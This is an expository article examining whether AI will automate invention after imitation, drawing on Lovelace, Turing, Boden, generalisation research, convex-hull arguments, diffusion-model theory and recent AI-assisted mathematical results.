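# Do tasks that require novelty resist automation longer than tasks that require imitation?

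## The claim that invention will be automated last

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do some kinds of work years before others, and people have long argued about the order. A common belief is that AI will master imitation tasks first and novelty-producing tasks last. An imitation task, such as translating a letter or drafting a standard contract, succeeds if the output matches what competent people already produce. A novelty-producing task, such as proving an open theorem or designing a new drug, succeeds only if the output is both new to the world and good.

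The idea is related to the distinction economists draw between routine and non-routine work, and it has shaped many survey forecasts about AI. If it is right, human scientists and engineers will continue to set the pace of discovery long after machines can do most office work.

### How language models learn, and how researchers test them

Most of the current debate is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

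Developers build such a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Grammar, facts and ways of solving problems all help with that prediction, so the model picks up a good deal of each. Its training distribution is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind occurs.

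Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces whole answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For years the judges were mostly people whom developers paid to rate answers. More recently developers have turned to checkers, which are procedures for determining reliably and with little effort whether an output is right, such as a set of tests for a computer program. A review of 2025 on programmer Simon Willison's weblog attributes most of that year's progress to long training runs of this sort. Models that practised on mathematics and code puzzles began to break problems into intermediate steps and go back and forth over them, though nobody had written those strategies for them.

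Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. The economist Tom Cunningham points out in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) that most benchmarks consist of questions people can already answer. Such questions are easy to mark, but a high score on them is mainly evidence about imitation tasks. A test of invention needs tasks such as solving open mathematical problems or beating a standing record, and its results are harder to interpret because people and models keep solving problems and breaking records.

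A task's automation date is the first time an AI system can do it as well as skilled people, but employers may not put the system to work until much later. In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* described models that could accomplish impressive things yet produced little economic value outside programming. The claim that invention will be automated last concerns automation dates, so a laboratory that still employs many chemists is weak evidence for it.

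### From Lovelace to 2025

The oldest form of the claim comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She was partly trying to temper exaggerated hopes. She also expected the engine to help science indirectly, because putting mathematics into a form that a machine could follow would show it in a new light.

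Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of her day gave her no reason to expect originality, but he denied that this proved them incapable of it. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other digital machine, including one that learned.

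Turing then took up a blunter version of the objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from something a teacher taught them, or from following well-known general principles. He added that machines surprised him all the time. He attributed the contrary view to a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to, the assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Working out consequences takes effort and can turn up things that nobody knew.

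Turing's most far-sighted suggestion was to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, partly by reward and punishment. The teacher of such a machine would often have little idea what went on inside it, so Lovelace's picture of a machine that follows orders fits it poorly. Turing saw that rewards alone carry very little information, so the machine would need some other channel of instruction. In modern systems, pretraining on text roughly fills that role. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion", which leaves room for a judge that is not a person.

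By 2025 machines could plainly learn, and the objection changed. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist he was interviewing why language models, which have memorised more or less all human knowledge, had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person with that memory would notice that two things cause related symptoms and see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025). Cowen had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and that nobody had asked them. Now he was less sure, and he passed on Patel's report that no one had given a good answer.

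The same month, Cole Wyeth (2025) broadened the charge in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*. "They have never done anything important," Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote of language models. He said they had produced no theorem that anyone cared about, no text that anyone would want to read in ten years, and no new insight in any science. He excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thought that intelligence consists of several distinct functions and that language models lack some of them, and he suspected that these included learning continually from experience and planning over long periods.

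One reader objected that almost no human being would pass this test either. Wyeth replied that the failure was more surprising in a system that knew far more than any person. He said he would change his mind if a model were the main contributor to a true and at least somewhat novel paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. Abram Demski, another researcher on the same forum, asked for counterexamples and passed on a rumour that a chemist, stuck on one step of a synthesis, had got a working fix from a model and could find no trace of the idea anywhere else. That is thin evidence, and in June 2025 RAND's commentary still reported no conceptual discovery by a language model.

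AI models have since contributed to mathematical discoveries. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for computer-checked mathematics, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic staff had found with Claude. Wyeth has conceded that the post's predictions were probably wrong.

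### The argument in four premises

Neither Patel nor Wyeth set out the reasoning as a formal argument, but most versions of it come to this:

1. A model trained on human examples learns the patterns in those examples.
2. What it produces stays within those patterns.
3. Invention requires leaving them.
4. Nothing else in an AI system supplies the missing step.

Therefore AI will automate invention last.

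Few people dispute that models learn patterns from their examples, but the argument also assumes that models stay within those patterns and that invention requires leaving them. Whether these premises are true depends on what counts as a pattern. If the word covers only particular facts and phrasings, invention certainly requires leaving the patterns, but models do that every day, for example when they add two long numbers that no one has added before. If it also covers rules, methods and styles of reasoning, it is much more plausible that models stay within their patterns, but much less plausible that inventors have to leave them, since plenty of good research applies a known method where nobody had tried it. It is hard to find one meaning of "pattern" that makes both premises true.

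Wyeth's own picture of human knowledge as a fine net raises a difficulty for this claim. In this picture, nearly every new question falls between the strands but close to one of them, and the model answers by extending the kind of thinking found in that strand. So the model does go a short distance beyond its examples. It is unclear how far a discovery has to go. Patel's imagined cure would not have to go far, since both symptoms are already in the medical literature and someone only has to connect them.

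Cunningham makes the best case for a ceiling on what models can do. When human judgement determines which answers count as right, a model can answer questions up to the limits of human expertise and only rarely past them. One query returns roughly what an expert would think, and a hundred more add little. The model still combines the knowledge of every specialty, which no single expert can do. But it cannot learn that an answer is better than the best human answer, because the people judging it cannot tell.

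The remaining premise is that nothing else supplies the missing step, and the argument depends on it more than its defenders in 2025 seem to have noticed. A program that verifies proofs will accept a correct proof that no mathematician has imagined, so reinforcement learning on checkable rewards can push a model past its examples and towards whatever works. Cunningham ties the steady rise in discoveries by language models to the shift to this kind of training, and calls the newer systems "knowledge-creating". When a reader asked about such training in February 2025, Wyeth answered that it would produce better coding assistants but would not extend to making discoveries. That was a reasonable prediction at the time, but it concerned how far a training method would reach and was no longer an argument from the nature of learning.

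Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. They imply that systems of this kind can never invent. The claim that invention will be automated last also assumes that some later kind of system will invent, and that AI will have mastered every imitation task by then. The premises don't support the second assumption. Some familiar work may be hard to automate for reasons unrelated to novelty, so invention could be automated before it.

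### A strong version and a weak one

People who say that invention will come last may mean either of two things, and different evidence bears on each.

The strong version of the claim is that novelty itself delays automation. On this view, if two tasks are equally difficult and equally easy to check, with as many examples to learn from and as much money behind them, AI will master the one that requires a result new to the world after it masters the other. The four premises are an argument for this version.

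The weak version is that tasks requiring novelty tend to be automated late because of other features that often accompany novelty. A new drug, for example, needs years of trials before anyone knows whether it works. An automated biologist still needs a laboratory, though Cunningham doubts that this need is universal, because harder thinking can replace some of the experiments in a field with a simple underlying structure. If the weak version is right, a cheaper or faster test could allow a whole field to be automated sooner. Such a test would help much less under the strong version, because the tasks would still require novelty.

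A discovery by a language model refutes the most extreme form of the strong version, that such a system cannot invent at all. A defender can then raise the standard for what counts as invention. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) sorted the year's results into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. But a good deal of human invention would fail the higher standard too.

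Matched comparisons would give better evidence. Researchers could test the same model on open problems and on theorems of similar difficulty that people have proved but that never entered its training data. A sharp drop in success on the open problems would support the strong version of the claim, while success that depended only on difficulty would count against it. The two sets would be hard to match. Many open problems are open because able people tried them and failed, so as a group they are harder than solved ones, and researchers who matched them carelessly would attribute the effect of difficulty to novelty. Other problems are open only because nobody has bothered with them, and those would bias the result the other way.

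*How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in public records a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in optimisation problems such as file compression and chess engines. All of these tasks produce novelty, so novelty cannot explain the differences between them. METR's candidate explanations include how much people spend on running models in each field, the cost of training for the work, and how much laboratories keep secret. The records count discoveries by both humans and machines, so they are only indirect evidence of what AI can do, but they fit the weak version better than the strong one.

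The weak version is harder to refute because it concerns a tendency, so one famous proof or one uncured disease cannot settle it. Testing it would require a broad list of tasks of both kinds, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, and a record of when each was automated. If novelty-producing tasks were automated no later on average, the weak version would be false. If they were automated later, but the gap closed among tasks with equally good checkers, the weak version would survive and the evidence would weigh heavily against the strong one. Drawing up the list in advance matters because news reports favour discoveries and rarely mention problems on which a model made no progress. METR took this precaution in its count of mathematical results by using lists of open problems that mathematicians such as David Hilbert and Stephen Smale had published long before.

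## What counts as novel

Sorting tasks into imitation and invention requires a definition of "new", and people use the word in several ways. The new thing can be a question, its answer, the method of reaching the answer, or an idea needed to express the answer. The premise that invention requires leaving known patterns is convincing for new ideas but much less so for new answers.

### Four kinds of novelty

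A *new input* is a question or situation that has not come up before in exactly that form. Almost all work has new inputs, since every patient, contract and broken program differs a little from the last. Cunningham argues that in many fields these reduce to a much smaller set of standard problems with known best methods. A model asked to forecast sales for an unfamiliar shop, for example, can recognise a forecasting problem and apply a textbook technique without inventing a new one.

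A *new output* is a product that did not exist before. The blogger Andy Masley asked Claude how many pieces of avocado toast, at Washington restaurant prices, would pay for the renovation of the city's Union Station. The answer was roughly half a billion. Masley had good grounds for believing it and thought nobody had believed it before, so if knowledge is justified true belief, this was new knowledge. He used the example to argue against the popular view that AI cannot create new knowledge, and added that two Google searches would have worked as well.

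A *new method* is a way of reaching an answer that nobody has used before, even if the question is old. Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Physics World reported that mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years without success. According to Nature, they had started by translating the problem into the language of probability. A GPT model skipped that step and found a proof less than a page long, though the mathematician Terence Tao observed that the proof implicitly linked numbers with probability anyway. Earlier AI solutions to Erdős's problems had used standard techniques.

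A *new concept* is an idea that people need before they can state the answer, or sometimes the question. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says that the main innovation in his most original preprint was its definitions and the language they formed, and that the theorem mattered less. No journal published the preprint, but he later used one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture, which permanently raised his standing. Someone counting theorems would have credited the later paper and missed the idea that the preprint introduced.

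Almost by definition, inventing a new concept means going outside known patterns. New inputs and outputs can fit known patterns, and a method that is new to one problem may be familiar in a neighboring field. The cure that Patel imagined, for example, would be a new output made of known facts. Anyone who claims that invention will be automated last therefore has to say which kind of novelty causes the delay. Limiting the claim to new concepts leaves out most of what inventors do, while counting any new output as novel sets a standard that machines met long ago.

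### Boden's distinctions

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and pointed out that "new" can mean new to the person or new to history. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who doesn't know *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl has still been imaginative. Boden thought psychologists should study personal novelty, since how someone reaches an idea does not depend on who else has had it.

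Tasks that require novelty need historical novelty, a result no one has produced before. Personal novelty, a result new only to its producer, is still evidence of ability, because a model that rederives a theorem absent from its training data has done what the first prover did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) similarly says that Newton's invention of calculus would be creative even if Leibniz had invented it first. It reports the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's explanation that Newton did not copy. Copying is much harder to rule out for a model trained on a large part of the published record.

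Boden also sorted ideas by how they arise. *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. *Exploring* means working within an established style of thought, which she called a conceptual space, and finding ideas that its rules already allowed. People can exhaust a small space such as noughts and crosses, but not the space of sonnets. *Transforming* changes the rules themselves, so that people can think of ideas the old rules excluded. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) gives the example of benzene. Chemists who assumed that all organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not conceive of benzene as a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption, which led to the field of aromatic chemistry.

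Transformation comes closest to what people mean by leaving known patterns, and Boden thought it rare. She held that the vast majority of historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploration, and that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. She also conceded that the boundary between exploration and transformation is vague. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that the old rules did not, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. If she is right, most invention stays within known patterns, and whether the rest leaves them is a judgement of degree.

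The BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the mid-1970s, are a good case for that judgement. They rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion from experimental data, but people had supplied the concept of mathematical laws of nature. Boden objected that the programmers had told BACON to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first, whereas the great step in the history of physics had been to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all.

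Her 2009 view that combination is the easiest form of creativity for people and the hardest for machines is now dated. Programs could pair ideas endlessly, but they lacked the knowledge of the world to tell which pairs were interesting. Pretraining supplies much of that knowledge, so this obstacle is far smaller for language models than it was for the programs she knew.

### Out of distribution, in which respect?

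Machine-learning researchers call a case out-of-distribution if it differs from the training examples in some respect. The term means little unless they say which respect. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) found six main types of generalisation in the tests that researchers run, including generalisation to new combinations, tasks, languages and subject areas. A model can pass one such test and fail another.

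Three senses matter most for invention:

- *Unfamiliar inputs* fall within the range of the training data but were rare there. A diagnostic model that learned mostly from adults, with a few children among them, meets such inputs in a children's hospital.
- *Unfamiliar combinations* have parts that all occur in the training data, though never together. A model that has seen red circles, red squares and blue squares may then meet a blue circle.
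- *Cases with zero probability in training* could not have turned up in the data at all.

Theory offers some reassurance about the children's hospital. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Extrapolate* that rigorous guarantees exist when there is a limit on how much more common a case becomes in use than it was in training. No such guarantee exists in general for cases that had zero probability in training, and a neural network's predictions on them can be arbitrarily bad. Unfamiliar combinations are a more hopeful special case.

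Which category a task falls into depends on how one describes it. Suppose a quantity doubles at every step, and a model has seen steps 0 to 10 but must predict step 12, which had zero probability in training. The model has seen step 9 and many pairs of steps that lie three apart, so "start at 9 and go on by 3" is only an unfamiliar combination. The method of Netanyahu and colleagues uses this by rewriting a prediction *h(x)* as a product, *f(x − x′) · g(x′)*, where *x′* is a known example and *x − x′* is the distance from it. (In general, *f* and *g* are lists of numbers, and the model multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.) Here *f(3)* is 2³ = 8 and *g(9)* is 2⁹ = 512, and their product is the right answer, 4,096.

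They proved that if the true relationship has this product form, the training data cover enough of the pairs, and the training error is small, then the error on the new cases is at most a fixed multiple of the training error. But if the quantity stopped doubling at step 11, no redescription would help, because nothing in the data would reveal the change.

This is a problem for the strictest current form of the premise. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes a language model as a statistical interpolator that has no basis for producing anything outside the convex hull of its training data, roughly the region that blends of the examples can reach. Applying the definition requires representing the examples as points in "an appropriate vector space". There are many such spaces, and an output outside the hull in one may be inside it in another.

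Researchers often call a task novel because it differs from the training data in a way that does not matter. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) covers more than 700 tasks that would count as out-of-distribution under common rules of thumb about chemistry or crystal symmetry. Most were not hard for the models. The test materials lay largely inside the training domain on tasks where the models did well, and outside it on tasks where they did badly. A good score on such a test may therefore show only that the test resembled the training data.

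Novelty can be hard to judge even in a toy example. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates different kinds of novelty with a model that learns to transform the string APPL. The string PALP is a new arrangement of known letters, and APPY is meant to introduce a new letter, Y. But Y already appears in the worked answer of the training example, so it is new only as part of a question.

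Hardly anyone can say what is missing from the training data of models trained on much of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then adding some. A misspelt word is wholly out-of-distribution for that model, though it is commonplace for a commercial chatbot.

### Four hard cases

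| Task | Input | Output | Method | Concept | Out-of-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sonnet about an unusual subject, such as tax refunds | New | New | Old | Old | As a combination of form and subject, though both are familiar |
| A bug fix in unseen code | New | Often old: a line that many programmers have written | Old | Old | As an input, though the type of bug is familiar |
| A theorem proved from known lemmas | Old, if the problem is well known | New | Old or new | Old | As a combination of lemmas |
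| Negative numbers, with no trace of them in the data | Can be old: a sum such as 3 − 5 | New | New | New | As a case with zero probability in training |

The bug fix is an imitation task, however strange the code. The theorem is a novelty-producing task, although every ingredient may be decades old.

Masley found it hard to imagine a model like today's inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data implied that they exist. He argued that training rewards models for keeping to human concepts and penalises them for straying, so they may be unable to form radically new concepts, even though they produce a great deal of new knowledge by combining existing ones. He thought this might keep them short of full human intelligence.

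One of his readers replied that people may not pass the test either, since negative numbers developed gradually and Einstein and Jackson Pollock had antecedents too. This is a fair point. No human inventor started with no trace of an idea, and anyone who can subtract already has a trace of negative numbers, because 3 − 5 looks like it should have an answer. Someone who drops the rule against taking a larger number from a smaller one has transformed a conceptual space in Boden's sense. But none of this shows that a model would take that step. To find out, we would have to withhold the idea from a model and test whether it comes up with it.

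Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, have begun to do this with a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model with knowledge only up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Their first results are far more modest. They gave models trained on old text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, the model saw a function that shifts letters five places along the alphabet and wrote the function that shifts them back, by changing a plus to a minus. Performance improved slowly with scale. The models were tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a much larger one could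 invent.

It does show that removing every trace of an idea is hard. Despite the filtering, one version of the model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and a larger one had information about the United Nations. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a more contained experiment that Sarnak proposed. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement in number theory, from its elementary form, without access to outside data and theory. Mathematicians proved the conjecture in the 1970s with advanced tools from geometry, so the question and its answer are old, but the prover would have to develop that theory itself or do without it.

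### Why a random string does not count

A string of a hundred random letters has almost certainly never been written before, since there are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ possibilities. Computers could produce such strings in Turing's day. If novelty alone were the goal, it would have been one of the first things to be automated.

Most definitions of creativity therefore require value as well as novelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". Alison Hills and Alexander Bird disagree, arguing that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it killed its victims too quickly to be useful for torture. They may be right about the word "creative", but a task has a purpose, and a useless output doesn't serve it. Paisley Livingston's weaker condition, that the product be effective for its intended end, is enough for judging tasks, though a clever weapon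 or a fraud can also meet it.

When the definition of novelty includes value, selecting good results becomes the hard part. Boden made this point about programs that randomly alter their own rules and breed from the best results. She wrote that making the transformations was relatively easy, but stating aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to choose was difficult. In computer art, people had to do the choosing. In better-regulated fields, such as finding leaks in oil pipelines, programmers could often write down the criteria and let the program select. Both kinds of program generated novelty in the same way, but differed in how easily people could define a good result. That favours the weak version of the claim about invention.

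### Who can tell that a result is new?

Earlier work often goes unnoticed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a mathematical research agent on 700 problems that a public database of Erdős's questions listed as open. Of the 200 candidate solutions that they could grade, 63 were technically correct and 13 answered the question Erdős had in mind. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The remaining five seemed new, but a more thorough search had already cut that count from nine, and the team thought it highly plausible that people had also solved these five without publishing the solutions. One solution appeared in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled an Erdős problem.

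Searching the literature and working out what each problem meant took the team longer than any other step. Proof assistants cannot help with this. Lean could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, without settling how new its ideas are. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces material from its training without giving credit. They read the agent's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied its three rediscoveries from published solutions, but they could not exclude an indirect influence, so nobody can be certain whether the results were new to the model.

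Headline counts of solved problems don't separate new solutions from existing ones. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding old solutions, which is useful but is not invention. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao complains that announcements often don't disclose how much a problem overlaps with earlier literature.

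The overlap is also a matter of degree. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results in ways that amount to real research. Experts may need a lot of time to decide where a proof falls on it, and a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed can solve even a famous problem.

Hindsight makes such changes look smaller than they were. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (Simonton, 2012) proposes defining creativity by the criteria for a patent, which require an invention to be novel, useful and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. Boden noted that a computer program met the last requirement decades ago with its design for a three-dimensional silicon chip. But examiners judge obviousness after they have seen the invention. A one-page proof of Erdős problem 1196 looks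 easy once it exists, but 60 years of failed attempts are better evidence of how hard it was to find. That evidence is missing for problems that few people have tried to solve, including many in the Gemini study.

Standards of value also change. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying they could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, but later generations recognised the idea as hugely valuable. Boden concluded that identifying creativity is not a purely scientific matter, because it depends on social judgements that change over time.

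Experts can limit hindsight by judging problems before they are solved. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, had criticised its use as a measure of AI progress because many of the solved problems were obscure and had straightforward solutions. He then picked 68 open problems that he thought would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. He calls the choice very personal and subjective, and says some of the 68 may have surprisingly simple solutions.

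## Whether learning from examples confines a model to what it has seen

The argument that AI will automate invention last depends on the assumption that a trained model's output stays within the patterns of its examples. People often shorten this assumption to "neural networks only interpolate." In everyday use, interpolating means estimating a value between known ones, such as the temperature at one o'clock from the temperatures at noon and two. Mathematicians have an exact definition for data with many measurements, which makes the claim testable.

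### The geometric claim

An example made up of *d* numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, is a point in *d*-dimensional space. The convex hull of the examples *x₁* to *x_N* is the set of all weighted averages *w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N* in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three points is usually a triangle. By the usual definition, a model interpolates when it makes a prediction for a point inside the hull of its training examples and extrapolates when the point lies outside.

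By that definition the slogan is false. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that once data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the convex hull of the old ones. A point is outside the hull if it lies further than every example in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adds that in such spaces nearly all the volume lies close to the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the part within nine-tenths of the radius holds 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.003%, so almost every point picked at random from the ball is near the edge.

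In 1988, Bárány and Füredi proved a theorem about points scattered evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, with a threshold of roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points, or about 11 trillion in 100 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues rely on this theorem and present the threshold as the number of examples at which a new point starts to fall inside the hull. The theorem in fact concerns all the points at once: if there are far fewer points than the threshold, almost certainly none of them lies inside the hull of the others.

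Getting a single new point inside the convex hull of the examples takes far more data. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that when the number of dimensions *d* is large, the chance of this is about *e*^(−*x*) with (*d*/2*x*)^(*d*/2) examples. In 100 dimensions, a 37% chance (*x* = 1) takes 50⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁸⁵, examples, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Correcting the theorem therefore strengthens the conclusion.

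Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections, because real photographs are not scattered evenly through a ball. In one test they took the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent each picture and kept a random few. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lay inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

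A network that recognises new photographs is therefore extrapolating nearly every time. If new photographs almost always lie outside the convex hull of earlier ones, a generator whose pictures were as varied as real photographs would also have to leave the hull constantly. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* puts the limit of language models at the hull, but in a space of this kind that limit would rule out most ordinary new sentences.

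A model's ability to handle inputs outside the convex hull of its training examples is weak evidence that it is inventive, because a new photo of a cat also lies outside the convex hull of a million earlier photos without being an invention.

### Interpolation in a learned space

A better version of the premise is that a new case may lie between old ones in the network's internal description of its input, even if its raw pixels don't. Similarly, every point on a curved road between two towns is between them for someone driving along it, though none lies on the straight line that joins them. The hull test uses straight lines, so it would count those points as outside. Balestriero and colleagues found that even when data lies along a single winding curve, new points fall outside the hull of earlier ones more often as the curve bends through more dimensions.

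Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied small networks that sort handwritten digits or photographs into ten categories. Each network's last internal layer described a picture with 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then rebuild the original 128. If the first network sorted pictures equally well from the rebuilt numbers, the compressed version had kept the information needed for sorting. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four. In this smaller space, the vast majority of test pictures lay inside the convex hull of the training pictures, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

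One could object that compressing data creates the appearance of interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues had tested eight popular compression methods on the corners of a many-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but the methods' two-dimensional pictures didn't preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers the objection by showing that the compressed version keeps the information the classifier uses, but it doesn't show that the network itself works in the smaller space.

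Even there, whether a picture lay inside the hull was a poor guide to whether the network got it right. The picture's distance from the nearest training examples was a better guide. On this version of the premise, errors should therefore become more common as cases get further from the examples, but no case is necessarily out of reach. This version is also hard to apply in advance. Training creates the internal space, and researchers can map it only afterwards, so they can't tell whether the solution to an unsolved problem lies between known ones.

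Blending two methods could also produce one that nobody has used. If methods are points in a space, the new method could lie halfway between the two. We can't infer how often that happens in a large language model from networks that sort pictures into ten categories.

### How an image generator departs from its examples

Diffusion models, which generate pictures, allow a more exact test because researchers can sometimes calculate their output. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

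*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) begins with a model that has learned to remove noise from its training pictures perfectly. At each step, the model calculates, for every training picture *xᵢ*, the probability *Wᵢ* that the current noisy picture *y* started as *xᵢ*. It then moves *y* in a direction proportional to the sum of *Wᵢ · (s·xᵢ − y)*, where *s* is a scaling factor that depends on the amount of noise. As *y* gets closer to one training picture, that picture becomes more probable and *y* moves more strongly toward it, until the process ends with an exact copy. Such a model can provably only reproduce its examples.

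Real diffusion models make original pictures, so they must fall short of the ideal noise remover in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli identified two causes in convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. Each pixel's update depends only on a small neighbourhood around it, and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. They calculated the best possible noise remover under those two restrictions. It moves each part of the picture towards the small patch of training data that part most resembles, and distant parts can end up matching patches from different pictures.

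Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. If each pixel depends on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, the restricted model can produce any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own neighbourhood. Horizontal stripes two pixels thick meet that condition, although neither training image contains a stripe or an edge.

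The theory's predictions also match the output of trained networks image by image. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, using four collections of small images of digits, clothes, objects and faces. For the best-matched network on each collection, the median agreement (*r²*, where 1 is a perfect match) was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula also reproduced the networks' error of drawing trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation, each pixel depends on a region less than about five pixels wide, so a leg forms without information about how many there already are.

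Newer image models often add attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. The unchanged formula's agreement with a model that had attention fell to 0.77, but a perfect memoriser's agreement with that model was only 0.48. The objects in the attention model's pictures were also more coherent. Kamb and Ganguli's mosaic explains part of what such a model does, and they left the rest to future work. Their result still counts against the view that better learning always brings more originality, because here the originality comes from limits on what the network can learn, and those limits happen to suit pictures.

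### Rare answers and rare tasks

For language models, the best evidence that training affects later performance comes from tasks with a fixed rule. Anyone who knows the rule of a simple cipher can decode an unlikely message as easily as a likely one. But because pretraining rewards a model for predicting probable text, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that a language model's accuracy would depend on how common the task, the input and the correct answer are. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found these effects. GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was improbable. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), from the same line of work, reports a larger gap. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time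 if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps, reduced the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on some of the same tasks. It did much better than earlier models on uncommon versions of familiar tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the usual first letters.

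The earlier pattern reappeared on harder tasks. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order became noticeably less accurate than ordinary sorting when every word began with the same letter. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable, and it used more tokens on improbable messages.

That 47% is a poor score for a task with a fixed rule, but it is also evidence that the model was not confined to what it had seen. Improbable sequences of words are very hard to guess, so a model that only repeated familiar text would have scored close to zero. The tested model must have applied the rule, though less reliably when the correct answer was improbable.

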